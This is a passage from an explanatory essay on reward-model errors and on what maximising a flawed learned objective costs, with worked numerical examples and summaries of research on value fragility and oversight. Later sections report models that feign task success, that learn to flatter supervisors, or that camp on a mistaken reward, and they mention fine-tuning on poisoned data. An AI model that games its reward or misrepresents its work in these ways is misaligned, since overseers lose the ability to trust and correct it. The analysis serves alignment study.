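| Robert Farah | yes | 0.032 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | yes | 0.031 |
| Martina Hingis | no | 0.031 |

At a tolerance of 0.008, ArmoRM ranked the correct name above the incorrect one in 7 of 12 pairs, a discriminative ability of 58.3 per cent. It treated only 3 of the 16 pairs of equally good names as ties, a specificity of about 19 per cent. Skywork V1 reached a discriminative ability of 83.3 per cent and a specificity of 25 per cent at a tolerance of 3 on its wider scale. It gave Djokovic −1.3 but gave Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3, slightly below the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, a wrong answer.

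A reward model can rank every good answer above every bad one and still be oversensitive. Viswanathan and colleagues prove this for a simple model in which the score is the true quality plus an error always smaller than half the gap between quality levels. The error never puts a bad answer above a good one, but it gives different scores to answers of equal quality. Treating scores within some tolerance of each other as ties only partly fixes this. If the errors are uniformly distributed, no tolerance can raise the average of the share of unequal pairs told apart and the share of equal pairs treated as ties above five sixths. Grouping the scores at the right thresholds raises that average to 1.

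In practice nobody knows the thresholds, so their method estimates them. It scores each answer four times with a few of the network's units switched off at random, to estimate how uncertain the score is. It then groups answers whose scores are probably close and replaces each score with the rank of its group. They tested this on prompts with several equally good answers, using a tolerance of a tenth of the spread of the scores.

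| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Grouped | Specificity, raw | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 42.4 | 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 | 96.0 | 45.2 | 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 | 82.6 | 41.4 | 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 | 85.4 | 35.4 | 56.0 |

Grouping raised the average of the two measures for all four models, though for GRM and ArmoRM it also blurred a fair number of real differences. They then used both kinds of score to train a single language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Grouped scores did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and the other 14 showed no difference that large.

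### Missing what matters and reacting to what does not

A smooth reward model can be insensitive to a distinction that matters and sensitive to one that doesn't. For example, a score that simply rises with answer length changes gradually, so its response frequency is low. It gives the two versions of the Schrödinger answer almost the same score because they are almost the same length, but it gives different scores to equally good answers of different lengths.

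The Wimbledon scores may have a similar explanation. The two singles champions score highest and two doubles champions score near the bottom, as they would if the score partly followed the player's fame. Viswanathan and colleagues did not test this. Their finding does not show that reward models are too rough, because "Djokovic" and "Farah" may lie far apart in the network's representation of the answers, and a smooth function can take very different values at distant points. The evidence shows that the scores depend partly on the wrong features of an answer, which is a different fault from having too little or too much detail.

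Spectral bias could still explain why a reward model misses a single wrong word. One training step on a pair changes the gap between its two scores in proportion to

K₁₁ + K₂₂ − 2K₁₂,

where K₁₁ and K₂₂ are the kernel entries of each answer with itself and K₁₂ is the entry between them. If the entries with themselves are 1 and the two answers differ by one word, so that K₁₂ is 0.9, this comes to 0.2. For two quite different answers with K₁₂ = 0.1, it is 1.8. The gap between the nearly identical answers then grows nine times more slowly at the start of training.

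The labels can cause the same failure even if the network learns fine distinctions without delay. Suppose that readers seldom notice the word "entanglement" and choose the correct answer only 51 per cent of the time. The difference in scores that best fits their choices is the logarithm of 51/49, or 0.04. If 60 per cent of them prefer the longer of two answers, the best difference for length is the logarithm of 60/40, or 0.41. Even a network with no spectral bias would learn to give length about ten times as much weight as the error, however long it trained.

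Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, blame the difficulty mainly on labels of this kind, which are noisy, subjective and reduced to a single verdict. They trained ten language models on a public set of human preferences from Anthropic, and none scored above 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they also gave the models each answer's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it refused the request, the best model reached 0.84. Length and refusals are visible in the text, so the models had failed to make full use of broad and simple cues. Noisy labels do not fully explain that failure, and a preference for smooth functions does not obviously explain it.

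Labels also cannot explain the size of some gaps. Under the preference formula, Skywork V1's score difference of 18 between Djokovic and Farah would mean that people prefer the first answer by about 66 million to one. A more likely reason is that each training pair usually has only one judgment of which answer is better. If a network can fit every judgment, the loss keeps falling as the scores move further apart, and nothing in the training data indicates that some answers are equally good.

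The most direct evidence on the cause comes from Chen and colleagues, who changed the training signal while keeping the same network. After supervised training, their judge scored 73.5 on RM-Bench. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning that rewarded it only for correct verdicts. Its RM-Bench score fell to 71.8, although its score on RewardBench, an older and easier test, rose from 84.2 to 85.4. The share of correct verdicts that did not rest on the relevant evidence rose from 11.5 to 21.6 per cent. When they also rewarded the judge for finding the differences that a larger language model had listed as decisive, its RM-Bench score rose to 76.1 and the share of such verdicts fell to 5.1 per cent.

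The difference in that comparison came from what the training signal specified. A bare verdict fits several explanations, just as the mazes with red doors fit two goals, and the network may learn a superficial one. The judge also writes out intermediate steps, a practice that made parity easier for transformers to learn. Every version of the judge wrote out its reasoning, so the experiment cannot separate this benefit from any remaining bias towards smooth functions.

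Reward models for robots show a similar ambiguity in their data. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 systems that judge from video whether a robot is carrying out its task. They collected 1,117 recordings of real robots, including some in which the robot made progress and then lost it, for example by dropping an object. The best systems ranked whole recordings well. But their moment-by-moment scores followed how much of the recording had played more closely than the actual state of the task.

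A score that rises steadily with time is a smooth approximation of one that falls when the object is dropped. But many of these systems learn from successful demonstrations, in which progress increases with time, so their data often don't favor either score. Some recent methods add reversed or failed sequences so that the correct score sometimes falls. Liang and colleagues did not measure frequencies, and their results do not isolate spectral bias as a cause.

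Yang and colleagues were able to identify the cause in their toy problem because they knew the true values and could train for longer. Researchers could do something similar for reward models, using pairs of answers in which one word makes one of the answers wrong. The longer answer would be correct in exactly half the pairs. They would calculate K₁₁ + K₂₂ − 2K₁₂ for each pair before training, then train copies of one pretrained network, some on ordinary human preferences and some on correct labels.

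If label errors are the cause, the copies trained on correct labels should be accurate on new pairs after an ordinary amount of training, however similar the two answers are. If spectral bias is the cause, even those copies should learn the most similar pairs last, though longer training should fix this. A third possibility is that the network has not learned the relevant fact. Researchers could check this beforehand by testing whether the pretrained model can identify the true statement about the cat.

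To study oversensitivity, researchers could add pairs of equally good answers and label each pair a tie. If the remaining gaps in score followed broad traits such as length or fame, that would suggest the learned reward is a smooth function of the wrong features. Only irregular jumps in score between close paraphrases of one answer would mean that the learned reward is too rough.

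## What a smoothed objective costs when a system pursues it

If training does leave an objective smoother than its designers intended, the harm depends on how the system uses it. Someone who uses a learned score to rate cases encounters its errors about as often as they occur in the data. A system that searches for the highest score ends up wherever the score is highest, so an error there determines the outcome. Below, "objective" means any learned score that something maximises, whether it comes from a reward model, a value function or a goal inside a trained system. The same arithmetic applies to all three, and it has no bearing on whether trained systems have goals.

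### A missing exception at the top of the range

Let each option be a number x from 0 to 1. Its true value is x up to 0.995 and −1 above that. Painkiller doses work roughly like this, with more relief up to a limit and serious harm beyond it. Suppose training fits the slope but misses the drop, so the learned value is x everywhere.

The average true value of an option drawn at random is 0.49, and the average learned value is 0.50, an error of about 0.01. But a system that picks the option with the highest learned value picks x = 1, which has a true value of −1. The best option has a true value of 0.995, so the system's choice is about 2 worse.

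A learned version that includes the drop but has ripples of height 0.05 everywhere has an average absolute error of about 0.03, three times as large as before, yet a system that maximises it loses at most 0.1. The option the system picks scores at least as high as the best one. The best option's score is at most 0.05 too low and the chosen option's at most 0.05 too high, so their true values differ by no more than 0.1. In general, a system that maximises a score that is never wrong by more than ε loses at most 2ε.

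Mean squared error ranks these two versions correctly, at 0.02 for the missing drop and 0.00125 for the ripples, but only because the drop is wide enough. If the drop covered only one option in 10,000, leaving it out would add a mean squared error of 0.0004, less than the ripples do, and the maximiser would still lose 2.

The position of the error matters too. If the drop lay between 0.4975 and 0.5025, the system would still choose x = 1 and lose nothing, because x = 1 would then be the best option. Moving a gap of fixed width and depth along the interval shifts the sine waves that make it up without changing their heights. The strength of each frequency in the error therefore does not determine whether the omission is harmless or disastrous.

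A system that searches less thoroughly is less likely to hit the drop. Suppose it draws some options at random and takes the one with the highest learned value:

| Options drawn | Average learned value | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | −0.99 |

Search helps in small amounts but does harm in large ones. The learned value keeps rising down the table, so anyone watching only that number would see steady improvement.

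### The case for severe losses

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, argued that the loss could be nearly total. Each of his examples omits one component from an otherwise complete copy of human values. A mind without boredom might replay one highly optimised experience for ever. A mind that valued the right feelings, but not the things those feelings are about, might enjoy the feeling of discovery without discovering anything. He claimed that several different omissions would be ruinous, though not that every omission would be. He also did not expect a powerful mind to restore the missing part by itself. He regarded human boredom as a peculiar product of evolution, and thought that most possible maximisers would explore only as much as was efficient, then repeat the best option they had found.

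Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalized the idea in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, limited resources eventually force trade-offs among them, and the system's score covers only some of them. They proved that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the system could reduce it further to raise its score. They also proved that the loss can be arbitrarily large if pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

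Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which happiness x and beauty y are limited by 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither can fall below zero. True value is x + y, but the score is x alone. A system that maximises the score moves from x = y = 3, where the true value is 6, to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, where it is 4.25. If beauty could fall to −10, the system would lower it that far to gain only 0.07 in happiness, and the true value would be about −5.7.

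Neth raises two objections to the theorem. First, the harm depends on how low the omitted attribute can go, and a maximiser that starts from x = y = 2 raises the value from 4 to 4.25. Second, the theorem's first condition excludes any measure of value that has a worst possible level. He proposes requiring instead that some omitted feature is above its minimum today and that every state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. When this holds, fully maximising the score leaves people worse off than they started.

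These results concern a score that ignores an attribute. Spectral bias would more often produce a score that tracks every attribute in general but misses a narrow exception. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) come closer to that case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, which considers learned values that agree with human values almost everywhere. They proved that, in a world that varies continuously, however small the permitted disagreement, some learned value function within the limit gives its highest score to the worst possible state. They construct this function by adding a thin spike to the true function at the worst point.

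One of their examples is a railway junction with two switches, which give four possible states. People value the states at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if one of them turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. A system could assign the same values to the first three states but 1.0 to the crash. With 20 switches there are more than a million states, and one wrong value like this would be enough to make the system choose a crash.

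Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the spike is not a natural function and that they have shown only that catastrophic functions exist, not that training is likely to find them. A preference for simplicity might make such functions rare, but they note that the probability would depend on the language used to measure simplicity.

In the junction example, a learner that had fitted only the separate effect of each switch, which is the low-frequency part of the target, would score the four states 0.95, 0.65, 0.35 and 0.05 and choose correctly. To prefer the crash, it would have to learn a strong interaction between the switches that the data contradict. Spectral bias therefore makes this kind of failure less likely. It does not help in the painkiller example, where the true values include a narrow feature that the learner leaves out.

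### The case for mild losses

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether small errors in learned values would be disastrous. ("X-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) She argues that people's values differ, probably even after long reflection, so human values cover a region rather than a single point. A system whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, in expectation, than leaving the future to some other person. It remains unclear how close a system's values must be to human values, and how close training gets them. She expects the distance to shrink with more data, unless training creates a system that only pretends to share the intended values.

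She also objects that Yudkowsky's examples remove a component of value rather than getting it slightly wrong. A face without a nose does not look human, but networks trained to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. She says she cannot describe a set of values that is close enough to human values for training to produce it but would still be disastrous to pursue. She doubts that valuing satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy would qualify.

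The arithmetic supports her for errors of that kind. Suppose satisfaction a and joy b matter equally, the possible combinations are limited to a² + b² ≤ 1, and the learned version gives satisfaction 10 per cent too much weight. Maximising that version loses about 0.1 per cent of the best possible value. *On the fragility of values*, a forum post, makes a similar argument about a system that maximises human values plus some other goal. It concludes that the resulting world would still be good if only a small amount could go to the other goal, and that values are fragile mainly when people first try to define them.

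Larger errors in the trade-offs can do much more harm. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant system whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but trades one against the other at the wrong rate, so it serves as many meals as possible with no satisfaction. A modest error can also be harmful if the system can collect the mistaken reward repeatedly, as in the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 100 but takes the agent 1,000 steps each time, an average of 0.1 per step. If the learned reward also gives 5 for each step spent one stage short of the goal, the agent gets the most reward by staying there and never reaching the goal.

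The main difficulty for Grace's argument is that spectral bias causes uneven errors. A narrow component of the objective can be almost entirely missing while the rest is accurate, as the fast wave was in the wide networks described earlier. Noses are broad features that appear in nearly every face, so a network should learn them early. A face generator also produces typical faces, whereas a maximiser looks for the highest-scoring case, which may be nothing like a typical one.

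Drug interactions suggest the kind of example Grace asks for. Suppose two drugs each relieve pain and have a value of 0.5 when taken alone, but are dangerous together and have a combined value of −1. If almost no training cases include both, a network that has learned the separate effect of each drug will score the combination at about 1. A system that maximises the score will prescribe both, because each drug raises the score on its own, so the search leads directly to the dangerous combination. The same is true of any upper limit on something that is otherwise good, such as a dose, a speed or a temperature.

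Grace also doubts that most systems will search so hard. She describes systems that push towards a goal in ordinary circumstances without taking every opportunity to advance it, and argues that users who cannot say exactly what they want have a reason to prefer such systems. In the table above, a system like this would draw ten options rather than a thousand. Cross and colleagues recommend a similar design, the quantilizer, which chooses at random from the top fraction of options instead of taking the best. In the painkiller example, choosing from the top tenth gives an average true value of 0.85, though one choice in twenty still exceeds the limit.

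People can still exploit a restrained system. The shop's assistant only answers the messages it receives, but once customers learned that it refunds opened software, such returns would soon be more than one in a hundred.

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes models that try to appear to have done a task well, possibly at the expense of other aims. Redwood suspects that a jumble of motivations that did well in training causes most of this behaviour, and does not think it reflects coherent misaligned goals. This is some evidence against the outcome Grace sketches, in which people basically get what they trained for. But a network that perfectly fitted a training signal rewarding the appearance of success would behave the same way, so the behaviour is not evidence that the models failed to learn fine detail.

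### Why a mistaken goal may persist

Some alignment researchers think learned values will generalise badly for reasons unrelated to smoothness or to a weak preference for simple solutions. They argue that evidence from the world corrects a system's mistaken beliefs but not its mistaken goals. If the shop's assistant believes refunds clear in a day when they take a week, bank records will show the error, and the assistant has a reason to correct it if it wants its plans to work. If the assistant has instead come to care about refunding everything, the bank records are consistent with that goal. When it reflects on its goals, it judges them by the goals it already has. Only the shop's staff can provide evidence against the goal, and only while they supervise the assistant.

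The same researchers argue that flawed training harms a system's values more than its skills. A badly designed task still teaches some general reasoning, but a system trained by a flawed supervisor learns the supervisor's flaws. If supervisors sometimes reward flattery, a system that shared their values would score lower than one that had learned to flatter.

One reply is that a model trained on large amounts of text already represents what people care about, so further training only has to connect its behaviour to that representation. If a few examples were enough for this, people could also check each one carefully. Carlsmith's estimate that a goal needs few weights supports this reply, but it applies equally to a goal based on a nearly right concept. Neither side has measured how hard it is to make that connection.

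If the pessimists are right, removing spectral bias would not give a network the intended goal, because a network that learned every detail of its training signal would also learn the supervisors' mistakes. Losing an exception would also be more serious in a goal than in a belief. A system that cared about its patients but didn't know that two drugs were dangerous together would have reason to find out, but it would have no such reason if the exception were missing from its goal.

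### Protection against small changes

A smoother objective is safer in one respect, because a small change to the input can't change the score much. If the ripples complete 100 cycles between x = 0 and x = 1, moving x by 0.005 from a trough to the next crest raises the rippled score by about 0.1 but the smooth score by only 0.005. With a jagged score, a customer could reword a message until it passed. A language model trained on an oversensitive reward model can exploit it in a similar way.

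But smoothness has the opposite weakness: the true value can change a lot while the score barely changes. Going from x = 0.994 to x = 0.996 raises the smooth score by 0.002 and lowers the true value by about 2. A customer gains little by rewording a request to the smooth assistant, but one who copies software and then returns it opened succeeds every time. Designers who smooth an objective to prevent abuse through rewording should therefore expect more abuse like the software return.

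### Training on the cases a search finds

The search that causes the damage can also find the exception missing from the learned objective. Testers choosing options at random need to try about 600 for a 95 per cent chance of hitting a drop that covers 0.5 per cent of the range, while the maximiser's first choice lands there. If a person reviews that choice before anyone acts on it, the error does no harm and provides a new training example.

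A smooth learner may even make better use of the correction. Suppose a report of −1 at x = 1 lowers the learned value by 2 there, by less at nearby points, and not at all beyond a distance of 0.05. The system then chooses x = 0.95, which is safe and only 0.045 below the best. If the correction reached only 0.001, the system would choose 0.999, 0.998, 0.997 and 0.996, failing each time, before reaching the best option at 0.995. The broad correction gives up a little value to avoid four more failures. In a real network, ordinary examples from just below the limit would pull the score back up, so the corrections might need extra weight.

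Training on these choices also removes one reason networks learn exceptions late, which is that ignoring a rare case adds little to the loss. If one training example in ten came from the system's own choice of x = 1, missing the drop would add about 0.4 to the mean squared error instead of 0.02. The exception would still lie close to ordinary cases, so the network could be slow to learn its exact boundary.

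Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed a version of this in which people can revise the score at regular intervals or switch the system off. In the worst case, the system might give up a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If the system wastes nothing, people can get steady improvement by scoring the attributes that currently matter most and revising the score before the world changes too much. Another remedy is to hold the omitted attributes fixed. With beauty held at 3 in Neth's example, maximising happiness raises the total from 6 to 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64.

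Neth doubts that people could carry out the full version of this plan, which requires them to measure every attribute and how much each one matters. If they could do that, they would hardly need a simplified score. He suggests instead stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse and then building a better score. People would only need to sense whether overall value is rising or falling, but this approach does not guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement.

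These remedies all assume that people notice the failure in time and can still change the system. The forum post *when is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, which addresses the question Cross and colleagues study, raises a concern about systems that go through alignment training only once, before deployment. An error in such a system would remain while the system got better at searching.

It is also unclear how many corrections a system would need. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) considers a large family of requirements, each with its own examples, loss and acceptable error, and asks how many of them a learner must see before it does well on the others. Any guarantee depends on assumptions about how the requirements it has seen relate to those it has not. That relation can be uneven. In fine-tuning experiments by Dubiński's group, training on poisoned fish recipes affected answers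 to questions about other maritime topics but not to ordinary questions. A correction about one pair of drugs might similarly extend to only a few related pairs, and people would then have to find the other dangerous combinations one at a time.
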